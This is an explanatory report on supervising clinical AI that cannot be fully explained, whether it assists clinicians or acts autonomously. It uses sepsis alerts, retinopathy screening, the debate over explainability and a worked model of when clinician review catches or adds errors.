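# Oversight of clinical AI that cannot be fully explained, in assistive and autonomous roles

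## What limited interpretability, assistive use and autonomous use mean

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that estimates risks, detects disease or guides treatment from patient records and medical images. Developers build most of it by machine learning, in which a program adjusts the parameters of a mathematical function until its outputs fit cases with known answers. The resulting function is often too complex for anyone to follow, and even its developers may not know why it flagged one patient and not another. How to supervise such software depends a good deal on whether a clinician reviews the output before it affects the patient's care, as two commercial products illustrate.

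The Epic Sepsis Model runs inside the electronic health records of hundreds of US hospitals. Sepsis is organ failure brought on by infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that links each hour of delayed treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. Every 15 minutes, the model uses a patient's age, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and other entries to calculate a score from 0 to 100. When the score passes a threshold, staff receive an alert and examine the patient. The system is assistive because its output goes to a clinician, who decides what to do.

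LumineticsCore, formerly sold as IDx-DR, diagnoses diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes. An operator photographs the patient's eyes in an ordinary clinic, and the software returns a diagnosis with no eye specialist present. The system is autonomous because its output takes effect without a clinician first approving the case. *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, by Abramoff, Tobey and Char, adds the legal condition that the creator of an autonomous system assumes medical liability for it. The paper is published on the site of the product's maker.

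### Three sources of opacity

People call a system a black box for reasons that have little to do with one another. One reason is complexity. Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, describe machine learning in general as a process whose inputs and outputs people can see, but not what happens in between. That is too sweeping, as the two versions of the sepsis alert show. Version 1, from 2018, was a penalised logistic regression, which has the form

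$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_nx_n$$

where $p$ is the estimated risk, each $x$ is a fact about the patient and each $b$ is a fixed weight. ("Penalised" means that the fitting procedure holds the weights small, so that the model does not chase chance patterns.) Anyone with the weights and a calculator could work out how much a fast pulse added to the score. Version 2, from 2022, is a gradient-boosted tree model. It adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left over. A single tree reads like a flowchart, but the sum does not, since the effect of a fast pulse now depends on what else is true of the patient in one tree after another.

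Secrecy is a separate obstacle. Version 1's formula was simple enough for a person to read, but it was proprietary, so not everyone who wanted to read it could. Epic makes full details of version 2's development available to its customers, according to Dutta and colleagues, which helps a hospital that has bought the model but does little for a patient or a researcher elsewhere. Publishing the weights would have shown readers exactly how version 1 worked, but most readers would understand version 2 little better even if every tree were published.

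Opacity can also come from a supplier. A foundation model is a very large model that one company trains on broad data and other companies adapt to their own purposes, such as the language models behind chatbots. A firm that builds a triage tool on a closed foundation model sends it the patient's details and gets text back. The firm may not know what the training data contained, it cannot inspect the parameters, and the owner may replace the model with a newer version. The firm is therefore accountable to the hospital for a component it cannot examine. Choosing a more interpretable model probably won't solve this problem. Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025), in *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, accept that interpretable alternatives may be impossible for generative AI. The firm can negotiate for a frozen version or for notice of changes, and rerun its own tests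 whenever the model changes.

### Interpretability and auditability

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a model gets from input to output. Auditability is the degree to which an outsider can use logs, version records and repeatable tests to reconstruct and check what a system did. A system can have either without the other, and the sepsis alert illustrates both cases.

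Version 2 is hard to interpret, but Mass General Brigham, a Boston-based hospital group, was able to audit it closely. From March to August 2024, the group's hospitals ran the model on live data from every adult patient and stored the scores without showing them to clinicians, which is called shadow deployment. The model version and training parameters stayed fixed throughout. Dutta and colleagues then compared the scores with outcomes in 198,494 hospital encounters and broke the results down by sex, race, type of hospital and week. They used the weekly figures to check for drift, which is a change in patients, equipment, practice or the model itself that alters performance after deployment. They detected none, though less than half a year is a short time in which to look for it. Anyone with access to the data could check how often patients who scored 40 turned out to have sepsis, even though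 nobody could have traced by hand why a given patient got that score.

Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model used a formula simple enough for a calculator, but a readable formula protects patients only if someone checks it, and for a long time this one lacked that scrutiny. Health systems commonly switch on sepsis tools without validating them on their own patients, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). Such validations usually report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. A 2026 review, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, calculates a pooled AUROC of 0.65 from outside groups' tests of version 1,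 compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

McNair and Price (2019), in *Health Care Artificial Intelligence*, wanted regulatory standards for clinical AI to cover "transparency or auditability". The choice between the two matters because an audit can establish how often a system errs and on which patients, but a doctor cannot tell from the audit whether a particular alert is wrong.

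### Explanations, and clinicians who trust them too much

To explain a single output, makers often supply a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method or the model itself produces afterward. It may be a heat map laid over a retinal photograph or a written rationale from a language model. An explanation is faithful if it identifies what drove the output, but many unfaithful explanations sound plausible. For example, version 1 of the sepsis alert used antibiotics among its predictors. Suppose a patient's score jumps because a doctor has just ordered antibiotics, but the explanation lists fever and a fast pulse. The patient may have both, and both are sensible signs of infection, but neither caused the jump. The score rose only because the doctor already suspected sepsis and ordered the drugs. One way to check is to delete the antibiotic order from the input, run the model again and see whether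 the score falls.

These terms are less settled than their definitions suggest. Wellnhofer (2022), in *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, calls explainability a fuzzy concept that writers often conflate with interpretability. In a brochure, "explainable AI" may therefore refer to a model that a person can follow or only to a heat map attached to a model that nobody can follow.

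Clinicians may also rely on an output regardless of the information that accompanies it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. A 2026 simulation in breast imaging, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave residents (doctors in specialist training) risk estimates from a language model, some of them deliberately wrong. The residents chose the right management in 84.0% of 150 assessments with correct estimates and in 67.3% of 150 with wrong ones. Early-stage residents accounted for the decline, while advanced residents' performance held steady. Automation bias may not explain the whole gap, since correct estimates may have helped residents do better than they would have alone.

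### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients that a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients that it clears. A clinician facing an alert needs a different number, the positive predictive value: the share of flagged patients who have the disease. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared patients who do not. Wong and colleagues tested version 2 of the sepsis alert at four US health systems. At the University of Michigan, 4.1% of the encounters they analysed involved sepsis, and at the threshold they studied the sensitivity was 60% and the specificity 83%. Scaled to 1,000 patients, and rounded, that gives:

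| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 25 | 16 | 41 |
| No sepsis | 163 | 796 | 959 |
| Total | 188 | 812 | 1,000 |

Of the 188 patients with an alert, 25 have sepsis, a positive predictive value of 13%. Of the 812 without an alert, 796 do not have sepsis, a negative predictive value of 98%. The 98% is less reassuring than it looks, because 96% of all 1,000 patients do not have sepsis and the alert misses 16 of the 41 who do.

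Predictive value depends on how common the disease is. If 200 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would yield 120 true alerts and 136 false ones, and the positive predictive value would rise to 47% with no change in the model. Predictive value also depends on the threshold, which people choose. Dutta and colleagues report that a threshold of 9 on the 100-point scale caught 82.4% of sepsis cases at their hospitals but also triggered alerts for 19.3% of patients without sepsis. The score is not a percentage risk, and the same threshold can perform differently at different hospitals. Wong and colleagues needed a threshold of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare's hospitals in Georgia to reach 60% sensitivity.

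The figures in any such table depend on who is counted as diseased and which patients are included. In the Boston data, 2.9% of encounters met one standard definition of sepsis and 1.2% met another, and the model's AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition. In 30% of the Michigan sepsis cases, the patient met the criteria within the first hour and had no blood count yet. The figures leave these cases out because the developer recommends disregarding scores that early.

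### Levels of autonomy

An image classifier's intended use, not its code, makes it assistive or autonomous. The intended use is the maker's statement of what the device does, for whom, and who will use it, and regulatory duties depend on that statement. McNair and Price distinguish automation, in which software replaces the professional's role in making a determination, from assistance, in which it provides information that the professional can evaluate independently.

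Bitterman, Aerts and Mak proposed a finer scale in *Approaching autonomy in medical artificial intelligence* (2020). A short summary of the proposal, *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, presents it as a risk-based model to inform regulation and clinical evaluation. It has five levels, which are easiest to see with a mammogram:

1. Data presentation: the software marks suspicious regions, and a radiologist reads the image.
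2. Clinical decision support: the software gives a risk score, and the radiologist interprets it.
3. Conditional automation: the software issues the recommendation for or against a biopsy, with a clinician available as backup.
4. High automation: the software does the same without a backup, for a defined population and setting.
5. Full automation: the software does the same with no such limits.

Levels 1 and 2 are assistive, and autonomy begins at level 3. Bitterman, Aerts and Mak advise developers to test opaque systems as assistive tools before trying them as autonomous ones. This is attractive because a clinician may catch unforeseen failures while the evidence builds up. But a trial of an assistive tool measures the clinician and the software together. If doctors override the software's bad outputs, good results for the pair are weak evidence of how well it performs alone, unless the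 trial also records each output and scores it separately. Verdicchio and Perin would stop short of full automation in medicine in any case, arguing that only humans can bear responsibility for harm.

Dividing systems into assistive and autonomous hides much of this. The National Academy of Medicine's *Meeting the Moment* describes assistive tools as those that involve a human "to some degree" in analysis and decision-making, which could cover almost anything. *Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* (Festor, Habli and colleagues, 2021) defines a scale from level 0, with no AI, to level 4, with no human backup. In drug dosing, level 1 means that clinicians can see a recommended dose. At level 2, the software changes the dose itself while a doctor watches continuously, as with experimental systems that control sedation during surgery. These systems are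 hard to classify because they act autonomously, changing the dose before anyone approves it, but the anaesthetist can take over at any moment and the scale leaves the final decision with the human. At level 3, nobody watches constantly, so the software has to recognise situations it cannot handle and call for help. A system can fail to meet this new technical requirement even if its doses are usually right.

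Some systems act alone only on certain cases. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* describes ChestLink, which has European approval and writes the reports for chest X-rays that it classifies as normal, without a radiologist seeing them. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, a legal analysis of EU data-protection law, calls systems partially automated when they make the medical decision but hand certain cases to a person. Handing a case to a clinician is called escalation. The safety of a product like ChestLink depends on the sorting step, because no radiologist sees an X-ray of a diseased lung if the software classifies it as normal.

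Other systems act first, and people review the results later. A text from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, discusses a machine-learning robot for eye surgery. The surgeon's situational awareness may be too limited for useful control during the procedure, so the text recommends continuous oversight together with periodic retrospective review, of individual patients or of whole groups. Retrospective review happens after any injury, so it can only prevent later ones. Software agents, which carry out tasks in other computer systems, need additional levels. A 2026 review, *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, grades them from agents that only suggest, to those that draft work for sign-off, to those that act within preset checks, to those that complete multi-step tasks alone.

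Assistive use is no more uniform than autonomous use. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) distinguishes workflows in which the clinician reaches a view before seeing the AI output from those in which the clinician sees the output from the start. Even researchers who register clinical trials use the labels loosely. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of 8,532 registered studies, found 6 trials labelled semi-autonomous, but 184 after coding for systems that run in a closed loop or adapt as they operate. It attributes the difference to inconsistent free-text labels and treats the larger figure as more reliable. A hospital can likewise learn little from the word "semi-autonomous" on a product sheet until it knows which cases the software decides by itself and when a person next reviews them.

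## Arguments over whether clinical AI must be explainable

The dispute over explainability concerns what clinicians and patients need beyond evidence that a system works. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, searched six databases and found 34 publications that argued for or against requiring explanations from clinical AI. The publications disagreed, and the split did not shift toward either side over the six years they cover. Loose use of the word "explainable" contributes to the disagreement, because an argument that supports interpretable models may not support post-hoc explanations.

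### Hidden errors and the pneumonia model

The best-known argument for explainability is that models trained on hospital records pick up patterns that are true of the records but would harm patients if doctors acted on them. Accuracy tests can miss these patterns, so someone has to be able to understand how the model makes its predictions before a hospital uses it.

The standard example dates from the mid-1990s, when a multi-institution project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate method, which produced readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's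 risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If doctors had relied on such a model and sent these patients home, the patients would have missed the intensive care that lowered their risk.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed this, for example by removing asthma from the inputs and retraining, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for instance, a network might have treated pregnancy as protective. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

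A conventional accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. The patients held back for testing had received the same care as the training patients, so those with asthma also tended to survive, and a model that classified them as low-risk would have scored well.

Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more flexible model to records of 14,199 patients from the same project:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

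Here $p$ is the risk of death, each $f_j$ is a curve showing how one feature changes the risk, and each $f_{ij}$ is a grid showing the joint effect of two features. (In logistic regression, every curve is a straight line.) Doctors can look at each curve and delete or redraw it. Asthma again appeared to lower risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably because those patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. The 1990s project had missed the lung disease and chest pain patterns, although it had readable models. A readable model helps only if someone who knows enough medicine to find a pattern odd takes the time to look.

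Blackman and Veerapen quote a reply from Alex John London, the most cited opponent of requiring explanations. He argues that the model estimated the risk of death under standard care, and that nobody should expect it to estimate the risk without that care. Given data on each patient's treatment, he says, even a simple system would learn that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. London is right that the fault lay in what the model was set to predict. But the researchers discovered the fault by reading a rule, and his remedy requires records of enough asthma patients who did not get intensive care.

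The pneumonia case is therefore a strong argument for letting experts inspect a whole model before deployment, but a much weaker one for showing a doctor an explanation with every output. The editorial *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare* summarises a similar distinction by Pierce and colleagues, who hold that accuracy is enough to justify a decision about the current patient and that explanations mainly improve care for future patients. The pneumonia case shows that whether accuracy is enough depends on how researchers measured it.

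### Consent and contestability

Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, argues from autonomy that people need adequate knowledge of their options to decide for themselves. Someone who receives an unexplained output doesn't know how it arose and can only choose whether to rely on it. If the doctor is in that position, the patient's consent is not fully informed either.

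Critics answer that informed consent has always required an account of risks and benefits, but never of mechanisms. Blackman and Veerapen add that patients already consent to treatment after an idiopathic diagnosis, in which the cause of the disease is unknown, or a diagnosis of exclusion, which doctors reach by ruling out everything else. The comparison is weakened by the fact that a doctor who makes an idiopathic diagnosis can still list the findings behind it, while an opaque model's output doesn't include the step from the findings to the diagnosis. But the critics' main point still holds, because a woman deciding whether to have a biopsy probably has more use for the false-positive rate among women like her than for an explanation of the software's reasoning.

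Blackman and Veerapen also argue that a clinician who has other information about which treatment to choose can explain her choice without the model's reasons, while a clinician who has none couldn't judge those reasons anyway. But most clinicians are somewhere in between. A doctor may be unable to estimate a patient's risk of complications but still recognise that the model has treated a worrying laboratory result as harmless.

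The case for explanation is stronger when a patient wants to contest a decision, especially one about scarce resources. A patient who doubts a diagnosis can ask for another test, but one who is denied an intensive-care bed because a model predicted poor survival cannot show that she would have survived with it. She can only challenge the basis of the prediction, such as an error in her record or a factor that should not count. *“Just” Accuracy?* therefore argues that procedural fairness requires explainability when AI helps allocate medical resources. Opponents reply that fairness requires good reasons and opportunities to object, which a hospital can provide even if its tools are opaque. Such a hospital can defend its policy of ranking patients by predicted survival, but it can't tell the patient denied a bed why her prediction was low.

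### Human control

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, worry most about loss of control. AI can spread quickly through a health system. It may be biased against some groups, rely on chance correlations or become unreliable when its inputs change, and validation before release won't catch every such failure. They argue that clinicians therefore have to oversee AI, and that clinicians who don't understand why it acts as it does can't oversee it and are only carrying out whatever was endorsed in a trial.

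Yet clinicians can overrule a system they don't understand. Hildt describes a tool in Copenhagen that listens to emergency calls and alerts dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests without giving reasons. In a randomised trial, dispatchers were free to ignore the alerts but had little basis for deciding when to do so. They seem to have ignored them often, and they did not recognise significantly more arrests with the tool than without it. Hildt suggests that the lack of explanations may have contributed, but no study has investigated the reasons, and the tool's many false alarms could also account for it.

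The control argument also depends on explanations being correct, but Cinà and colleagues concede that current ones can be inaccurate or deceptive. Their conclusion is milder than their title suggests. They find no decisive reason to abandon research on explanations, and they suggest that regulators could let makers choose and justify an explanation technique instead of imposing one.

### Proven accuracy as a substitute for explanation

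London argued in a 2019 paper that rigorously tested accuracy should take priority over explanation. Doctors often don't know why a disease develops or why a treatment works, and plausible theories have misled them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would prevent cancer from returning, until clinical trials proved them wrong. Choosing a less accurate test because it is easier to understand can lead to patients' deaths.

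Durán and Jongsma support this with a theory of knowledge called computational reliabilism. They argue that a doctor can justifiably believe an output if the process behind it has proved reliable, even if nobody can follow that process. In their view, deciding what to do next also depends on professional judgement and the patient's values.

A common objection is that a doctor who disagrees with an opaque system has no rational way to decide who is right. This is too strong. Suppose the doctor is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the model is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the model is right is

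$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 0.69$$

The track records favour an answer, but the errors may not be independent. In Copenhagen, the dispatchers and the software tended to miss the same patients.

The doctor also needs to know the model's accuracy for patients like the one in front of her. Imagine a model that is right for 950 of 1,000 patients (95%) but for only 20 of the 50 who have asthma (40%). An audit would reveal this if someone thought to count asthma patients separately, and an interpretable model might prompt someone to do so.

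### Where the drug analogy fails

Opponents of an explanation requirement often compare AI with drugs. Doctors prescribe lithium, metformin and acetaminophen because the evidence shows that they work, although nobody fully understands how. By the same reasoning, doctors may use an opaque model that has performed well in trials.

Unlike an approved drug, a clinical AI system can change after its trial, because the developer can retrain the model or replace the foundation model underneath it. The trial results then come from a version that patients no longer receive.

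Drug trials also define which patients they enrol, and doctors can often expect similar effects in similar patients elsewhere. A model's performance depends on equipment and working habits as well. Blackman and Veerapen cite a model for diabetic retinopathy that surpassed eye specialists during training, but at a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting made many of the photographs ungradable. Blackman and Veerapen reply that a clinician can compare a patient with the people in the training data, but comparing age and ethnicity would not have revealed the poor lighting. The contrast with drugs also has limits, because drug trials often enrol unrepresentative patients and go out of date, as Cinà and colleagues point out.

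Both differences are reasons to lock the AI system's version, test it where it will be used and keep monitoring it, but they give little support for requiring explanations. London could accept this and still insist that tested accuracy matters more than explanation.

The more serious difference is that a doctor chooses a drug, while a model helps her make the choice. A psychiatrist may not know how lithium works, but she can explain why she prescribed it for this patient and what would have changed her mind. If she prescribes it because an opaque model recommended it, she may be unable to explain either.

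Blackman and Veerapen prefer to compare AI with clinical guidelines, which they also call black boxes. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. But a guideline states when its advice applies, so any doctor can read it and see when it doesn't fit a patient. The models that London defends are well tested, unlike many guidelines, but doctors can't read them to make this check. Doctors' acceptance of guidelines is therefore little reason for them to accept opaque models.

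### Whether an explanation can justify a single decision

Some critics think post-hoc explanations fail at the task clinicians want them for. In a 2021 paper discussed by Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam accept that explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour. But they argue that for an individual patient, users often cannot tell whether an explanation makes sense and fall back on unwarranted intuition. Babic and colleagues, also in 2021, object that post-hoc explanations are after-the-fact rationalisations that give users only a false sense of understanding.

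Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection applies mainly to images. If a heat map highlights a kidney, the doctor sees a kidney, but the model may have responded to another property of the same pixels. Entries in a health record, by contrast, have clear meanings, so if an explanation singles out body-mass index and glucose, a doctor can consider whether those are sensible grounds. This is a good answer to the worry that doctors can't understand explanations, but it doesn't establish that the explanations are faithful. The sepsis explanation imagined earlier was clear, but it left out the antibiotic order behind the alert.

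Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a separate explanation of a black-box model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model completely, people could discard the model and use the explanation. Rudin adds that if a tenth of explanations are wrong, users can't trust them. That goes too far, because doctors routinely use tests with 10% error rates. They can do so because researchers have compared those tests with a reference standard. Explanations have no agreed standard of this kind, so a doctor may not know whether their error rate is 10% or 50%.

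### Models that are interpretable from the start

Rudin argues against building black-box models for high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model would perform as well. She denies that interpretability generally reduces accuracy. When the data consist of meaningful items such as age or blood pressure, she writes, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well once analysts have prepared the data properly.

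Her technical argument is that a finite dataset rarely singles out one best model. Many different models may predict almost equally well, and she calls this collection the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied it is, the more likely it is to contain a model that people can read. Finding that model can be hard. One approach is to minimise

$$\frac{\text{training cases misclassified}}{\text{all training cases}} + \lambda \times \text{size of model}$$

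where size might be the number of rules. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the procedure adds a rule only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. On criminal-justice data from Florida, this approach produced three short rules that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score with more than 130 inputs.

Results from medical records provide some support for Rudin. Caruana and colleagues' readable pneumonia model had an AUROC of 0.857, compared with 0.849 for a boosted ensemble, a kind of model that usually beats simpler methods. For hospital readmission, predicted from 3,956 features, the two types of model scored nearly the same, at 0.7833 and 0.7835. But the readable readmission model had more than 4,000 terms, and the paper illustrates it with the six most influential terms for each of three patients. Every term can be inspected, which helps when someone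 suspects a particular fault, but there are too many for a doctor to read them all.

Blackman and Veerapen object on mathematical grounds. Let $F$ be all possible models, $I$ the explainable ones among them and $A(f)$ the accuracy of model $f$. Then

$$\max_{f \in I} A(f) \leq \max_{f \in F} A(f)$$

because restricting a search cannot improve the best available result. This is correct, but the two sides may be equal, and Rudin's claim is that they often nearly are. The inequality also concerns the best model that could exist. Developers have limited data and have to settle for the best model they can find, and a readable model may help them notice errors in the data and build a better one.

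Rudin's argument is harder to defend for images. *Explainable AI in radiology*, a white paper from the Italian Society of Medical and Interventional Radiology, describes an inherent tension between accuracy and explainability. In *Black-box AI in Medicine*, a thesis defending the use of opaque models, Mishra says that models deliberately restricted to be interpretable are unlikely to match deep learning at classifying images. He argues that interpretable models depend on human understanding of the subject, which is unlikely to grow as fast as data and computing power.

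Rudin's answer is the prototype network, which compares parts of a new image with parts of training images and adds up the similarities to reach a decision. In one example, it identifies a sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. She reports accuracy close to that of the original black boxes. These comparisons determine the output, so the explanation is faithful, but it can be incomplete. The network learns its own measure of similarity, so a radiologist may see that it treats two patches of lung as alike without knowing in what respect.

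Rudin's paper predates the clinical use of large language models and does not address them. Her proposed rule would ban a black box only where an equally good interpretable model exists, and Allen and colleagues concede that interpretable alternatives to generative AI may be impossible. The rule might therefore not restrict software that drafts a clinical note from a conversation. Developers can sometimes limit the opaque part of a system by using a language model to extract facts from the notes and a readable score to calculate the risk. A clinician could then check the extracted facts against the notes.

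Rudin's weaker proposal, which would be easier to apply, would require makers of black-box models to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. When Epic replaced its sepsis formula with a sum of decision trees, such a report would have shown hospitals how much accuracy they gained by giving up a formula they could read.

### Accepting opaque systems only in assistive roles

Blackman and Veerapen conclude that opaque AI is unacceptable in autonomous roles but not in assistive ones. They cite European fundamental rights and argue that patients should be able to understand and appeal decisions about their care. When the system is assistive, a clinician makes the decision and the patient can ask them for reasons.

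Most of their other arguments don't support treating assistive and autonomous tools differently. If a patient can validly consent to an assistive tool knowing only its risks and benefits, she can consent to an autonomous retinal scan with the same information. If good trials justify trust in an unexplained output, they can do so whether or not a doctor sees it first. European law cannot settle the ethical question for hospitals outside Europe.

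The right to appeal remains, but it protects the patient only if the clinician has her own reasons for the decision. A clinician who follows a score because it is high can tell the patient little more than that the score was high. Blackman and Veerapen cite evidence that clinicians struggle to distinguish accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones. They use it to question the value of explanations, but it is an equally strong reason to doubt that clinicians are an effective safeguard.

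The division between assistive and autonomous systems can mislead, because an autonomous system's mistake is sometimes easier to correct. If LumineticsCore wrongly diagnoses retinopathy, an eye specialist can examine the patient and correct the mistake before treatment, although a patient whose retinopathy it misses has no reason to see a specialist. If an assistive tool gives a patient low priority for the last intensive-care bed, the doctor on duty may have no independent way to judge the prediction and no time to look for one. Whether someone with independent evidence can check the output before it does harm therefore matters more than whether a human is involved. Autonomous systems often remove that check, so Blackman and Veerapen's rule may still be a reasonable default. Adding an explanation to an autonomous system would not restore the check, because nobody would read the explanation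 until the decision had taken effect.

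## How an error reaches the patient with and without a reviewing clinician

A clinician who reviews an AI system's output can correct its errors, but she can also overrule it when it is right. Suppose the system handles $N$ cases and gets a share $e$ of them wrong. The reviewer catches a share $c$ of its errors and wrongly overrides a share $o$ of its correct outputs. The number of errors left is

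$$N[e(1-c) + (1-e)o]$$

The first term counts the errors she misses, and the second counts those she introduces. For 1,000 yes-or-no diagnoses, assume that the AI errs on 5% and that the clinician overrides 2% of its correct answers:

| | AI errors left | Reviewer's own errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Reviewer catches 60% | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| Reviewer catches 30% | 35 | 19 | 54 |

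Review helps only if the clinician corrects more errors than she introduces, that is, if $ec$ is greater than $(1-e)o$. Here, she must catch more than 38% of the AI's errors. A more accurate AI raises this threshold. If the AI erred on only 1% of cases, there would be 10 errors to catch in 1,000 cases and about 20 wrong overrides, so review would do harm even if she caught every error.

According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in *JAMA* argues that when an AI consistently outperforms humans working alone, it also outperforms humans working with it, and that clinicians who try to correct it will probably make its performance worse.

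### The clinician's own accuracy

The essay may be right about particular tasks, but an AI can be more accurate than a clinician and still benefit from her review. Suppose she forms her own view before she sees the output. Of the 50 cases that the AI gets wrong, she is right about 40 and sticks to her view in 30 of those, so $c$ is 60%. Of the 950 that it gets right, she is wrong about 95 and sticks to her view in 19 of those, so $o$ is 2%. Alone, she would make 105 errors and the AI would make 50, but together they make 39.

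The clinician and the AI do well together because she rejects 75% of the bad advice she disagrees with, but only 20% of the good advice. If she rejected half of the advice she disagreed with, whether or not it was correct, they would make about 78 errors together, more than the AI would make alone. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) measures this ability to tell good advice from bad by calculating how often people accept correct and incorrect advice that conflicts with their first decision.

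In the remaining 10 cases, the clinician makes the same mistake as the AI, so her review can't catch it. If they shared 40 of the 50 errors, she could catch at most the other 10, or 20%, however carefully she checked.

Real values of $c$ and $o$ are hard to obtain. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a language model that gave advice inside the patient records of 16 Kenyan clinics. A panel of physicians found actively harmful advice in 115 of 1,469 encounters, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. Some of the other 48 may not have been catches, so $c$ could be below 48/115, or 42%. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of all encounters, so they may have ignored some harmful advice along with everything else.

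A later trial in Kenya, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, offers limited evidence about $o$. The panel examined 1,000 outputs that came with red alerts, which the software issued when it classified a clinician's entries as incorrect or harmful. The panel rated 918 outputs definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians rejected the advice in 232 encounters and followed only part of it in 573. Every case in this sample had triggered a red alert, so $o$ would probably be lower across all cases, but 2% may still be too low an estimate.

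### From errors to harm

The model counts all errors equally, which can be misleading. Suppose 10 of the AI's 50 errors are missed cancers and the rest are minor. A reviewer who catches 9 of the cancers and 6 of the minor errors has a $c$ of only 30%. If her 19 wrong overrides are also minor, she raises the total number of errors from 50 to 54 but cuts missed cancers from 10 to 1, so most patients would want her to review their results.

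Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, trace risk through five stages: a weakness in the data or design, a faulty output, the clinician's response, a change in care, and harm. The values of $c$ and $o$ describe only the clinician's response. Someone may still correct a false alarm before it leads to a biopsy, and a correct output can do harm if it sends specialists more patients than they can see. Sebin and Karaman Sebin say existing evidence can't establish how often AI injures patients, partly because incident databases don't record how many times people used each device safely.

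Review can also delay treatment. If a clinician doesn't see a sepsis alert for an hour, a patient who needs antibiotics gets them an hour later, even if the clinician agrees with the alert immediately.

### What determines how many errors a clinician catches

To catch an error, a clinician usually needs evidence that the AI didn't supply. A radiologist can look at the X-ray herself. A doctor checking an AI-drafted consultation note has to compare it with her memory, and *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* warns that omissions aren't always apparent from the text. A colleague who reads the note a month later has even less evidence to check it against.

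She also needs time, and she may spend less of it on checking as the AI improves. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which models how people check AI-drafted work in general, predicts that a better AI won't necessarily reduce the number of errors they miss. For example, if $e$ fell from 5% to 2.5% while $c$ fell from 60% to 20%, the reviewer would still miss 20 errors per 1,000 cases. This prediction is not a finding about clinicians, though automation bias could have a similar effect.

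Whether a reviewing clinician stops an error also depends on how easily the clinician can override the AI. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), a critique in the *BMJ*, gives the hypothetical example of an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule and judges it to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the output is easier, but the patient may then undergo an unnecessary biopsy. She is free to override it, but she then has to document and justify her decision, and she faces liability if the nodule turns out to be cancer.

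In a 2026 commentary, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen set out four conditions for meaningful oversight. As Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises them, clinicians need:

- knowledge of the system
- time to assess its outputs
- authority to challenge its recommendations
- practical ability to intervene

A reviewer can have one of the last two without the other. An anaesthetist may have the right to stop a pump that controls sedation, but that is little use if she can't reach the controls or learns of the dose only after the patient has received it. A hospital can't demonstrate any of the four by collecting signatures. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* notes that required sign-offs document that a review step took place, but not that the reviewer had effective control.

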